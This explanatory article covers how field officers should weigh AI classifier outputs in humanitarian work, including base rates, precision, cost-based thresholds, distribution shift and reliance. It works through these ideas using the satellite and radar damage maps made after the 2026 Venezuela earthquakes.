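# Calibrating reliance on AI classifiers in high-stakes humanitarian decisions

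## What a classifier's score tells a person who must decide

Aid agencies and governments use artificial intelligence to sort large numbers of cases before a person looks at any of them. The software is usually a classifier, which assigns each item, such as a building, chest X-ray, household or text message, to a category. Most classifiers compute a score for each item and flag those that score above a threshold. In humanitarian work, these flags influence which damaged buildings a team searches, whom a clinic tests for tuberculosis, which families receive cash and whether an asylum office treats a young person as a child. Calibrating reliance means weighing these outputs according to how often they are wrong and in which direction.

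The person who must decide is typically a field officer who had no part in building the system. Suppose she receives a list of 670 buildings that a classifier has flagged as severely damaged, out of 10,000 in her district. Her teams can reach 200 of them before dark. The note that came with the list gives the tool's accuracy as 95%, but it could be that only 27 of every 100 buildings on the list are severely damaged. She could easily mistake the 95% for that share.

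### Two kinds of error and the base rate

The 27 comes from the confusion matrix, a table that compares the classifier's output with ground truth, which is the best independent finding available about each item, such as an engineer's inspection or a laboratory test. A flagged item is a true positive if it has the condition and a false positive if it does not. An unflagged item is a false negative, or miss, if it has the condition and a true negative if it does not.

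Sensitivity (called recall in machine learning) is the share of items with the condition that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of items without the condition that it leaves unflagged. Both rates describe the classifier's output when the truth is known, but the officer knows only the output and must judge whether the condition is present. For a flagged item, she needs precision (called positive predictive value in medicine), the share of flagged items that have the condition. Precision depends on both the classifier and the base rate, which is the share of all items that have the condition where and when the classifier is used.

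For example, after an earthquake, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% might process 10,000 buildings in each of two districts. Severe damage affects 2% of the buildings in the first district, which is far from the epicentre, and 30% in the second.

| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged and flagged (true positives) | 180 | 2,700 |
| Damaged, not flagged (misses) | 20 | 300 |
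| Sound but flagged (false positives) | 490 | 350 |
| Sound, not flagged (true negatives) | 9,310 | 6,650 |
| Precision | 27% | 89% |
| Share of unflagged buildings with damage | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.9% | 93.5% |

The 490 false flags in the first district are 5% of its 9,800 sound buildings. They outnumber the 180 correct flags because the district has so many more sound buildings than severely damaged ones. An officer who sends a crew to every flagged building will waste almost three trips in four in the first district and about one in nine in the second, even though the software is the same. Unflagged buildings are more likely to have severe damage in the second district, where the rate is about 1 in 23, compared with about 1 in 470 in the first. So the officer in the second district has good reason to act on a flag, but rather less reason to assume that an unflagged building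 is sound.

Overall accuracy does not show either change. It is slightly higher in the district where the flags are far less dependable, and a program that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate there. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn that comparing accuracy across samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful, and that accuracy treats a false positive and a miss as equally bad, which they seldom are.

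The same effect has long been familiar in medicine. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) describes a demonstration by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health institute, for rapid COVID-19 antigen tests. With sensitivity fixed at 80% and specificity at 98%, a positive result was right 2.0% of the time when 5 people in 10,000 were infected, and 81.6% when 1,000 in 10,000 were.

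People find this hard, including people with relevant training. Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Between 65% and 93% of the participants got each problem wrong, and the physicians did not do significantly better than the students on a score that combined correctness with confidence. The average score was negative because confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones. The sample is small, and the four open-ended problems required the exact figure (allowing for rounding), so a rough but useful estimate counted as wrong. Still, an officer who reads "90% sensitivity" as "90% of the flags are right" is mistaking sensitivity for precision, which is a common mistake in studies of such problems.

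Presenting the figures as whole-number counts helps somewhat. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised crossover trial with 329 medical and psychology students, 36.2% correctly worked out the predictive value of a positive test from counts of people, compared with 21.6% from odds and likelihood ratios. Because almost two-thirds failed even with counts, an agency would probably do better to calculate the expected number of false flags itself and print it at the top of the list.

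The two-district example simplifies by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed while the base rate changes. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* limits this assumption to tests with the same reference standard and similar settings and populations, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that features of a study or population can make both rates vary with prevalence. Damage near an epicentre might be more severe as well as more common, and a flattened building is presumably easier to detect than one with a cracked column. Precision could then differ between the districts by more than the difference in base rates alone implies.

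### From a score to a threshold

Many systems show the officer the score itself. The score is most useful when it is a calibrated probability, meaning that it matches the observed frequency, so that about 70% of the items scored 0.7 have the condition. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to weather forecasting and reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated chance. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) that put the chance at 40 to 49%, so the forecaster's estimates were slightly too low in that range. Checking the calibration of a forecaster or a classifier requires many predictions and a record of the outcomes.

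A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability in this sense. Many machine-learning methods produce overconfident scores, too close to 0 or 1, unless developers take steps to prevent it. Developers usually correct the scores by comparing them with known outcomes for items not used in training, then fitting a curve that converts scores into probabilities. Calibration alone is not enough. Flores and colleagues give the example of a forecast that assigns the average rate to everything. A tool that scored every building in the first district at 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but would give the officer no new information.

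If a score is calibrated and also separates the cases, she can derive the threshold from the consequences of error. Let p be the probability that a building has severe damage, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss, each relative to the correct decision. If she flags the building, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If she leaves it unflagged, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper course when

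(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

When a miss does nine times as much harm as a false positive, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The threshold is higher when a false positive does the greater harm, as it might if a flag removes a household from an aid list. Silva Filho and colleagues get 0.8 for a case in which false positives are four times as harmful. A common default, 0.5, is right only if the two errors are equally harmful. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) provides the formal claim behind the rule, which is that calibration is enough to make this threshold the best one for someone who sees only the score.

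An agency must decide how bad each kind of error is before it can use the formula. Weighing an hour of a crew's time against a person under rubble is a moral judgement, and an agency that leaves the threshold at its default has made that judgement too, even if nobody discussed it. The formula also shows why it can be sensible to act on a flag that is probably wrong. In the first district, a flagged building has only a 27% chance of being damaged. But if missing a damaged building is nine times as bad as a wasted visit, a visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of damage is above 10%.

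The rule fails when the scores are not calibrated for the place of use. Developers of medical tools often train on data in which the condition is much more common than in practice, as Flores and colleagues note. Suppose the damage classifier is calibrated for a collection in which half the buildings are damaged, but the officer uses it in the district where 2% are. To correct a score, she multiplies the odds it implies by the local odds of damage, 2 to 98. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes a probability of about 16%, and a score of 0.5 becomes 2%. If she applies her threshold of 0.1 to the uncorrected scores, she will flag buildings whose real chance of damage is as low as about 1 in 440. To flag only buildings with at least a 0.1 probability of damage, she would need a threshold of about 0.84 on the uncorrected scores.

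Flores and colleagues show that a classifier supports the decision as long as its scores fall on the same side of the decision threshold as the true probabilities, even if they are badly off elsewhere in the range. An agency with a settled threshold can therefore concentrate its checks on items that score near it. If the base rate is uncertain, the scores have to be accurate over a wider band.

The derivation fails in a different way when there are more flagged buildings than possible visits, because it treats each building separately, as if a visit to one took nothing away from another. With 670 flags and 200 visits, every wasted trip takes the place of one that might have found something. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) expresses this constraint for a medical referral system as a limit on the sum of true and false positives, and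 adds that the limit varies over time and between settings.

Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, give a procedure for setting a threshold under a capacity ceiling. They compute one threshold that minimises a weighted sum of misses, false positives and disparity between groups, and another at which the number of flags just fits the available capacity, then use the stricter of the two. In their experiments, the capacity limit determined the threshold in over 80% of the configurations. That percentage depends on the limits they chose to test, so it does not carry over to a relief operation, but the mechanism does. Once the ceiling binds, the effective threshold is the score of the lowest-scoring building that the teams have capacity to reach, and refining C_FP and C_FN does not change it unless more teams become available.

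The order of the list then matters a great deal. If the teams pick 200 of the 670 flagged buildings at random, they can expect to find about 54 of the 180 damaged ones. They should find more by starting with the highest scores, if the scores rank buildings well. Lengthening the list helps only up to a point. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models a service in which flagged people compete for limited places with people who come forward on their own. Lowering the threshold at first improves results, because more places go to flagged people with much to gain. Lowering it further worsens results, because people with less to gain take some of those places.

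Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness objectives must give way to operational limits. That conclusion is arguably too hasty for humanitarian use, where the limit is often a budget that somebody could change. An officer who keeps only the shortened list loses the evidence for changing the budget, which is the number of buildings that nobody visited even though the consequences of error would justify a visit.

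### Whether a published figure applies

These calculations need a sensitivity and a specificity, which come from a test that somebody ran elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Its mildest form, label shift, is a change in the base rate alone, and multiplying the odds as above corrects for it. That correction assumes that somebody knows the local base rate and that a damaged building looks the same in both places. If the items themselves differ, because of other roofing materials, another camera, smoke, or a dialect absent from the training messages, adjusting for the base rate will not correct the scores.

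In their 2026 study of explainable AI (XAI), *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues used a skin-lesion classifier that performed strongly on held-out images from its own dataset. Its AUC, which measures how well scores rank cases with the condition above cases without it, was about 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Yet small rotations, blurring or changes in brightness could greatly alter its prediction for the same lesion. The interface also displayed a score for how closely each image resembled the training data. This kind of score can warn a user about a single unfamiliar item. To learn how well the tool works in a given district, an agency needs local validation, which means testing it against ground truth from the population and conditions in which it will be used. A high AUC can't replace that test. It doesn't even show that the scores are calibrated, because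 AUC depends only on how they rank cases.

A published accuracy figure runs together three questions, which an officer can put separately:

- Did the test measure the same thing?
- Did it draw on the same kind of population?
- Did it serve the same decision?

If the people who labelled a test set judged damage from satellite images, the classifier's published score measures agreement with their judgement, and a building that looks whole from above may still be unsafe to enter. This applies to any damage map drawn from overhead images, including those of the 2026 Venezuela earthquakes. Researchers use the term construct validity for whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) strictly separates this from external validity, which is whether a finding holds for other people and places, because evidence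 for one is not evidence for the other. A tuberculosis classifier, for example, can be tested against accurate laboratory results but on patients very different from those at a camp clinic, which is a reason for tuberculosis programmes to set thresholds from local data.

The decision matters because the same error rates can be acceptable for one use and unacceptable for another. A list with 27% precision may be good enough to guide a survey drone but indefensible as a basis for refusing a family assistance. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that developers and users must demonstrate validity for the specific claim and use, and cannot infer it from predictive performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey about the evaluation of language models, similarly says that those who publish scores should state beforehand the intended interpretation,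 the population and the decision use. If a tool's supplier cannot provide all three, the officer has in effect no accuracy figure for her own case.

### Trust and reliance

Even people who have the right numbers may not act on them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the source of much of the vocabulary here, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability, while reliance is what they do with the output. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, and an officer may follow a list they doubt because only three hours of daylight remain and there is no other list. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the other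 reasons people rely on a system. A staff survey that finds high trust in a tool is therefore weak evidence of how staff use it.

Over-reliance means following outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right. Lee and See describe over-reliance on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe under-reliance by paper-mill operators, who rejected automated controllers and missed the potential gains. A classifier's failure to flag something can also be a wrong output, so an officer who treats every unflagged building as safe over-relies on the tool whenever it has missed an unsafe one.

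Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, which is a different meaning from the one calibration has for probabilities. They also describe resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An officer who places the same moderate trust in the flags from both districts may be about right on average but still shows poor resolution.

Researchers disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used novices, and found three methods. Ten studies took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision. Under this view, if an officer already knew that a building was damaged and the classifier agreed, her decision counts as appropriate reliance even though the advice changed nothing. Another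 ten looked at cases in which the person's first judgement differed from the advice, and recorded how often people switched to correct advice and how often they kept a correct judgement of their own. The remaining two measured whether the advice made the decision better or worse. The second method is the most informative for an agency that wants to know whether its staff can spot errors, but it requires a record of what the officer thought before she saw the flag, which an operation in a hurry is unlikely to keep.

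Another problem with judging reliance by outcomes is that a good decision can count as over-reliance. By the usual definition, an officer in the second district has over-relied if she follows a flag and finds a sound building, even though such flags are right 89% of the time. In practice, it makes more sense to judge reliance by what was likely before the outcome was known. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the classifier where it is more likely to be right than the alternative, and departs from it where it is not. In doubtful cases, the choice depends on the consequences of the two errors. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this standard. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and compares people's results with those of a rational decision-maker who faces the same task.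 This comparison distinguishes two losses, one from following the advice too often or too seldom overall, and the other from failing to tell one case from another. An officer who follows too often may need only the classifier's local precision, while one who cannot tell cases apart needs more information about each building.

### Conditions in humanitarian work

People can calibrate their trust in a classifier only if someone can find out whether its outputs were correct. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have extended trust calibration from well-defined problems, where this is possible, to situations in which the goals and possible outcomes are themselves unclear. Humanitarian decisions include both kinds of problem. There is a correct answer to whether a storey has collapsed, but which of two families is in greater need depends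 on a definition of need that reasonable people contest, and a classifier can be accurate only relative to the definition its builders chose.

Even where an answer exists, ground truth is scarce, especially for missed damage. Precision is easier to estimate because teams visit flagged buildings anyway. Estimating sensitivity also requires visits to unflagged buildings, where the misses are. In the first district, a team would have to inspect about 470 randomly chosen unflagged buildings to expect to find one damaged building. Few managers will spare crews for this in an emergency, so the misses go unrecorded and the tool appears better than it is.

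In the first days after a disaster, the officer may not know the base rate, and so may not know whether her district resembles the first or the second. She can find out by having her teams visit a small random sample of flagged buildings. If they visit 30 and find severe damage in 8, the plausible range for precision is roughly 14% to 44%, which is wide but rules out 89%. The sample needs to be random because the 30 highest-scoring buildings would give too favourable a figure.

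Finally, people harmed by a classifier's errors can rarely contest them. Someone trapped in a building that the classifier missed cannot appeal, and a household left off a cash list may never learn that it was scored. When the classifier wrongly flags a sound building, the crew sent there can report the error. Misses produce no such report, so an agency that judges its classifier by complaints will undercount them unless it also samples people and places that the classifier did not flag.

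## Building damage maps after the 2026 Venezuela earthquakes

Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026. About a week later, the Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage* put the death toll at around 1,700, with thousands missing. It also reported an official count of 855 damaged or destroyed buildings, including 189 total collapses, and a satellite estimate of 58,870. Other satellite maps gave totals between the official count and that estimate.

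An agency cannot send engineers to every street in the first days after an earthquake, so it needs satellite or aerial images. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts still make most rapid damage maps by eye from such images, which is slow and costly. Classifiers can cover a whole coast within hours, and established mapping services appear to be adopting them. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) lists UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite centre, among the bodies that reportedly use such models.

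Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab mapped the damage in Venezuela with HASTE, a platform for analysts who do not write code. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a charity that organises volunteer mapping, used its own tool, fAIr. Corey Scher of the City University of New York and Jamon Van Den Hoek of Oregon State University made a third map from radar data, which NASA released.

### From pixels to a verdict on a building

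HASTE trains a new model for each satellite image. As Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues explain in *HASTE* (2026), an analyst outlines some patches of the post-disaster image and marks them as background, intact building or damaged building. The platform trains a neural network on those patches, and the network then assigns a class to every pixel in the scene. HASTE overlays building footprints, which are outlines drawn before the disaster, and calculates a damage fraction for each building:

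d = (pixels in the footprint classed as damaged) / (valid pixels in the footprint).

If the network classes 60 of a building's 400 pixels as damaged, the damaged fraction d is 0.15. Someone has to choose the cut-off above which a building counts as damaged. This one counts if a single damaged pixel is enough, but not if the rule requires a fifth of the roof. Because d is a share of an area and not a calibrated probability, a value of 0.15 does not mean that 15% of such buildings are damaged.

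An analyst who can see that a large area is undamaged can mark it with one rough outline. During training, HASTE then penalises the network for predicting any damage there. This is a quick way to reduce false positives, but if the analyst misses a collapsed house inside the outline, the network would presumably learn to miss it too.

The platform also has a faster method, in which the analyst clicks on individual buildings instead of outlining patches. A pretrained vision model has already turned each building's pixels into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model (logistic regression) learns from the clicks and rescores the scene in seconds. Robinson and colleagues tested this method on xBD, a public collection of satellite images from 19 past disasters with about 850,000 labelled buildings. With 1% of the training labels, the best versions reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with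 0.77 for a conventional network trained on the same share. With 10%, they reached 0.91, compared with 0.88 for the conventional network trained on every label. The lab used the slower method in Venezuela, and the report includes no matching experiment for that method.

fAIr works from two images. HOT's dataset page, *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, describes one model that finds building footprints in a picture taken before the earthquakes and another that compares pictures from before and after. The second model grades each building as undamaged, minor, major or destroyed. On the xBD scale, which its training data used, missing roof elements or visible cracks count as minor damage, the partial collapse of a wall or roof as major, and complete collapse as destroyed. Because HOT had trained the model in advance, it could start without any labels from Venezuela. The drawback is that the model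 learned from other countries' buildings, which is the distribution shift that Microsoft tries to avoid by spending an hour or two on each round of local labelling.

The radar map involves no photograph. The European satellite Sentinel-1 sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes, which it can do at night and through cloud. Analysts compare echoes from before and after an event. A common measure is coherence,

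γ = |⟨s₁s₂\*⟩| / √(⟨|s₁|²⟩⟨|s₂|²⟩),

where s₁ and s₂ are the echoes from the same spot on the two dates, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the angle brackets stand for an average over neighbouring pixels. Coherence is near 1 if the surfaces that reflect the pulse have not moved relative to one another and falls towards 0 if they have. A wall that turns into rubble lowers it sharply. So can a cleared plot or a car park that has emptied. Scher and Van Den Hoek attached their results to existing footprints and gave each building a yes or a no. In Bernama's *Venezuela Earthquakes May Have Damaged Nearly 59,000 Buildings*, the researchers describe a preliminary assessment of "abrupt surface changes consistent with damage", which is a more modest claim than that the buildings are damaged.

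The World Food Programme (WFP) has a similar tool, Augmented Building Damage Assessment, which also compares Sentinel-1 data from before and after a disaster. According to WFP (2026), after a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Colombia in August 2026, the tool assessed 2.1 million buildings in less than five hours for under 20 dollars and flagged 8,918 of 81,266 buildings in the city of Pereira. The project page gives no accuracy figure. It describes the tool as detecting "possible building damage", but its caption for Pereira says the 8,918 buildings were damaged.

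### Why the counts differ

The table gives the main counts for Venezuela. The fAIr totals combine the three grades of damage in the 2 July dataset.

| Source | Area | Data from | What it counts | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HASTE | La Guaira coast, about 210 km² | Five optical scenes after 24 June | Damaged, without grades | 8,400 of about 72,000 |
| fAIr | Catia La Mar | 27 June | Minor, major or destroyed | 3,063 of 24,495 |
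| fAIr | Catia La Mar, La Guaira and Caraballeda | 26–27 June | Minor, major or destroyed | 6,741 of 48,291 |
| fAIr | Caracas | 26 June | Minor, major or destroyed | 13,827 of 157,252 |
| Radar | Whole affected region | 25 June | Surface change consistent with damage | 58,870 |
| Official count | Venezuela | About the end of June | Includes 189 total collapses | 855 |

Much of the spread comes from what each source counts as damage. Across all six areas that fAIr covered, it graded 821 buildings as destroyed, 2,839 as having major damage and 18,409 as having minor damage. A writer could therefore use the same map to report 821, 3,660 or 22,069 damaged buildings, depending on which grades they included. The official count of 855 does not confirm fAIr's 821, although the two are close, because only 189 of the 855 were total collapses, the nearer equivalent of fAIr's "destroyed". Either fAIr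 overcounted collapses more than fourfold, or officials had not yet reached most of them, or both.

Cioppa and colleagues find that studies across the research literature also define damage assessment in several incompatible ways. Even Microsoft's lab has used two definitions, counting minor damage as damage in its xBD experiments but as no damage in its main comparison with ground inspections after a 2023 tornado.

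The HASTE report also gives only a single total for the coast, so it can't be compared with fAIr's 3,063 for Catia La Mar. The shares look similar, with HASTE flagging 12% of the buildings not hidden by cloud and fAIr flagging 14% of those in its three towns. But the two maps may not have flagged the same buildings, and HASTE took its building footprints from an existing map while fAIr detected its own.

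The radar estimate is harder to reconcile with the others. Its figure of 58,870 buildings is larger than the total number of buildings, damaged or not, that fAIr found in the three coastal towns. Unless fAIr's footprints missed many buildings, more than 10,000 of the buildings flagged by radar must be elsewhere. They do not seem to be in Caracas, where, according to the HOT dataset, the radar product detected no damage. fAIr graded 1,753 buildings there as destroyed or seriously damaged. Both systems assessed the same city, and different definitions of damage cannot explain why one found major damage and the other found none.

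A low false-alarm rate would not establish how many of the radar flags are right, because precision also depends on the base rate. Suppose analysts set the cut-off so that at most 1% of undamaged buildings are flagged. *The power of data* (2026), the United Nations Development Programme's account of its own work in Venezuela, reports 1.7 million structures in the affected area. If the radar map covered about as many, a 1% rate could produce up to 17,000 false flags, or 29% of the 58,870 flags. For the 2.1 million buildings in the WFP's Colombian assessment, the same rate would allow about 21,000. These estimates assume that the 1% rate holds in the place of use, which is doubtful if vegetation, weather or traffic changed more between the two satellite passes than they had when the analysts set the cut-off.

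News outlets reported the radar figure less carefully than the researchers, who wrote that the buildings were "likely damaged or destroyed". CBS News' *Race to find Venezuela earthquake survivors* (2026) kept some of the doubt with "may have", but the Bernama story opens by stating that close to 59,000 buildings were damaged or destroyed. A field officer who learned of the estimate from the news could easily have mistaken it for a count.

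### Agreement between systems as evidence

HOT's first check was to compare the systems with one another. It placed their results on a grid of small hexagons known as H3 and treated cells that more sources had flagged as more certain. This is sensible, but how much a second flag adds depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. The rule is

odds after the second flag = odds after the first × (share of correctly flagged buildings that the second system also flags) / (share of wrongly flagged buildings that the second system also flags).

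Suppose a building flagged by one system has a 60% chance of being damaged, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If a second system flags 80% of damaged buildings and 5% of sound ones, regardless of what the first system flagged, a second flag multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the chance to 96%. But if the second system tends to make the same mistakes as the first, it might flag 90% of the damaged buildings and 50% of the sound buildings that the first system flagged. A second flag then multiplies the odds by only 1.8 and raises the chance to 73%.

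fAIr and HASTE are somewhere between these extremes. They use different models and training data, which should make some of their errors independent. But both look down at roofs, and both used images from the same two companies, Vantor and Planet. A tarpaulin or a deep shadow that resembles rubble could fool both, and damage under an intact roof will escape both. The radar map is more independent, since it measures something else. HOT nevertheless left it out of the combined layer that it prepared for human checking, because people cannot confirm a radar signal by looking at a photograph. The source whose agreement would have meant most was therefore the one that HOT could not use.

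Earlier damage maps have not always agreed. After the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, outside researchers compared an earlier Microsoft map with a similar one from Google at the locations of health facilities. Robinson and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a value that low, at least one map must have been wrong about many facilities, though kappa cannot show which.

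An agency that acts only when two systems both flag a building is more certain of the damage, but it also misses more damaged buildings. If two independent systems each find 80% of the damaged buildings, both will flag only 64% of them. HOT avoided these extra misses by sending volunteers the cells that either fAIr or Microsoft had flagged.

### The volunteers' vote

The volunteers worked in MapSwipe, an app in which people judge small pieces of satellite imagery. According to *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*, by the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), 600 volunteers contributed in four days. The app asked whether an area had suffered any damage, and they could answer only yes or uncertain. According to HOT's *Validated damage areas*, HOT accepted damage as confirmed if more than half of the people who saw a cell marked it as damaged. Otherwise, including in a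 tie, the cell stayed uncertain.

The same data show that volunteers saw only flagged areas. Each cell has a field for the AI source that flagged it, which can be fAIr, Microsoft or both, with no option for neither. The volunteers' check can therefore catch false positives, but it cannot find damaged buildings in cells that neither system flagged. An agency that takes "human-validated" to describe the whole map will rely too much on the blank areas.

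The volunteer vote is an incomplete test even of false positives. Volunteers could not mark an area as intact, so an uncertain cell might contain undamaged houses, have a blurred image or have divided opinion. If volunteers accept 70 of 100 cells, the other 30 are therefore not necessarily false alarms. Each cell also covers roughly 2,000 square metres, which is larger than a house, so an accepted cell shows that something in it looks damaged but not which building.

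Counting votes works best when people err independently. If each of five volunteers were right 70% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. But the volunteers all looked at the same picture, and a picture that misleads one person tends to mislead others. HOT warns in its slides that several people can be wrong together, that divided votes are hard to act on, and that remote checking needs to be used alongside field data.

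HOT could use the same volunteers to estimate how much visible damage the classifier missed by mixing a random set of unflagged cells into their queue without identifying them. If volunteers found visible damage in 10 of 500 such cells, for example, HOT could estimate that about 2% of all unflagged cells had visible damage. Volunteers would need a way to report that they saw no damage.

### Estimating a total from a sample

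HASTE's validation report starts from a sample of buildings, which an analyst labels by eye. Because the sample includes unflagged buildings, the report can estimate recall as well as precision. It also estimates the total number of damaged buildings with a 95% confidence interval. In the standard textbook version, an analyst labels n randomly chosen buildings out of N and finds that a share p is damaged. The estimated total is N × p, and the interval is

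N × p ± 1.96 × N × √[ (p(1 − p)/n) × ((N − n)/(N − 1)) ].

The last factor is the finite-population correction, which narrows the interval when the sample is a large part of the whole. If an analyst labelled 300 of the 69,000 cloud-free buildings on the Venezuelan coast and found 36 damaged, the estimate would be 8,280 damaged buildings, give or take about 2,500. The correction would barely change this interval because the sample is such a small part of the total. With a sample of 300 in a town of 1,347 buildings, it would narrow the interval by about 12%.

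Validation also makes it possible to work out the number of damaged buildings from the number of flags. Multiplying the number of flags by precision gives the number of correct ones, and dividing that by recall gives the total number of damaged buildings, including those the map missed. The HASTE report gives precision and recall for several places struck by Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica in 2025 and for the city of Toamasina in Madagascar after Cyclone Gezani in 2026. The last column applies this calculation to each place.

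| Place | Precision | Recall | Damaged buildings for every 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black River, Jamaica | 82% | 96% | 85 |
| Montego Bay, Jamaica | 71% | 86% | 83 |
| St. Elizabeth, Jamaica | 91% | 76% | 120 |
| Toamasina, February | 79% | 97% | 81 |
| Toamasina, March | 87% | 83% | 105 |

The lab used the same method throughout, but it flagged too many buildings in some places and too few in others. The report gives no precision or recall for Venezuela. If the error rates there were in the range of these five, the 8,400 flags would correspond to about 6,800 to 10,100 damaged buildings. That range is illustrative, since storms and earthquakes damage buildings differently.

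The confidence interval covers only sampling error. For Black River, the lab estimated 31,000 damaged buildings, with an interval from 26,000 to 37,000. The estimate leaves out buildings smaller than 50 square metres, which may be many of the homes in a poor district. Cloud also hid 65,000 of the area's 110,000 footprints, and an agency that counted those as undamaged would make a much larger error than the interval suggests. In most places, the analyst labels the sample from imagery, so precision and recall measure only agreement with an expert's reading of the scene, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge. The interval does not widen to account for kinds of damage the expert cannot see.

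### What overhead images miss

This problem is acute in Caracas, where, according to the HOT dataset, damage is largely to soft storeys or inside buildings. A soft storey is a floor much weaker or more flexible than those above it, often a ground floor with shops or parking where other floors have walls. In an earthquake, the building's sideways movement concentrates there. The columns may crack or lean, or the whole floor may give way and let the upper storeys drop almost intact. A satellite image taken from directly above still shows a roof of the same shape in nearly the same place. The dataset offers its Caracas layer only as a screening aid for human review.

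No threshold can recover this damage, and more volunteers would not help, because it leaves almost no trace in the image. Finding it requires another source, such as an oblique photograph of the façade, a drone survey or an engineer's inspection. UNDP and the government began drone flights in early July, and these now produce three-dimensional models of damaged neighbourhoods. Until someone has checked it in one of these ways, an unflagged apartment block in Caracas should count as unexamined.

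Sentinel-1 can measure changes that no photograph shows, but those changes are not always relevant to mapping damage. ESA's *How Sentinel-1 measured movement of Venezuela quakes* (2026) reports, from passes on 18 June and 24–25 June, that the ground around Caracas rose by 65 centimetres. This measurement does not show which buildings failed.

### Tests against inspections and sharper images

The best result for Microsoft's approach against ground truth comes from Rolling Fork, a small Mississippi town struck by a tornado in March 2023. For *Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, Robinson, Nsutezo and colleagues (2023) labelled 153 examples in an image taken the next day and scored 1,347 buildings. The American Red Cross later supplied inspection results, 830 of which the researchers matched to a building. With major damage and destruction counted as damage, precision was 0.86 and recall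 0.80, meaning that about one flag in seven was wrong and the map missed one damaged building in five.

The researchers had also tested the map against 250 buildings that they labelled from the satellite image. In that test, precision was 0.96, or one wrong flag in 25, and recall was 0.74. The two samples differ, and the definitions of damage may too, but the gap in precision suggests that an agency with only an image-based test could underestimate how many flags are wrong.

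Tornadoes tear off roofs, and that damage is the easiest to see in satellite images. The evidence from earthquakes is less encouraging. When the outside researchers checked Microsoft's 2023 Turkey map against the known condition of health facilities, its specificity was 94% but its sensitivity was only 43%. If 20 of 100 facilities in a district were damaged, the map would flag about 9 of them, miss the other 11, and wrongly flag about 5 undamaged ones. A facility without a flag would still have a 13% chance of being damaged, compared with 20% without the map. When the researchers pooled predictions over a wider area, sensitivity rose to 71% and specificity fell somewhat, so the map was better at finding damaged areas than damaged individual facilities.

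This result could mean that the Venezuelan total is much too low. If four in five of the 8,400 flags were right but the map had found only 43% of the damaged buildings, about 15,600 buildings would have been damaged. Nobody has shown that this is the case, and health facilities are not typical buildings. Still, Robinson and colleagues describe their maps as conservative. One reason is that a collapsing building may throw rubble outside its old outline, where the damage fraction does not count it. HASTE now also calculates the fraction within 10 and 20 metres of the footprint to include this rubble, but in a dense neighbourhood the 20-metre margin will often include rubble from the house next door as well.

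The labels that models learn from also have limits, because they can depend on which images people used to assess the damage. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared human labels from drone and satellite images for 15,814 buildings after three American hurricanes. The drone images had a resolution of a few centimetres per pixel, and the satellite images 30 to 80 centimetres. Both sets of labels used the same damage scale and building footprints. They disagreed for 29% of the buildings on the most favourable count, which used whichever satellite view matched the drone label when a building had several, and for 36% on the least favourable. Two satellite views of the same building disagreed in only 7% of cases, so inconsistent labelling of the satellite images cannot explain most of the disagreement between drone and satellite labels.

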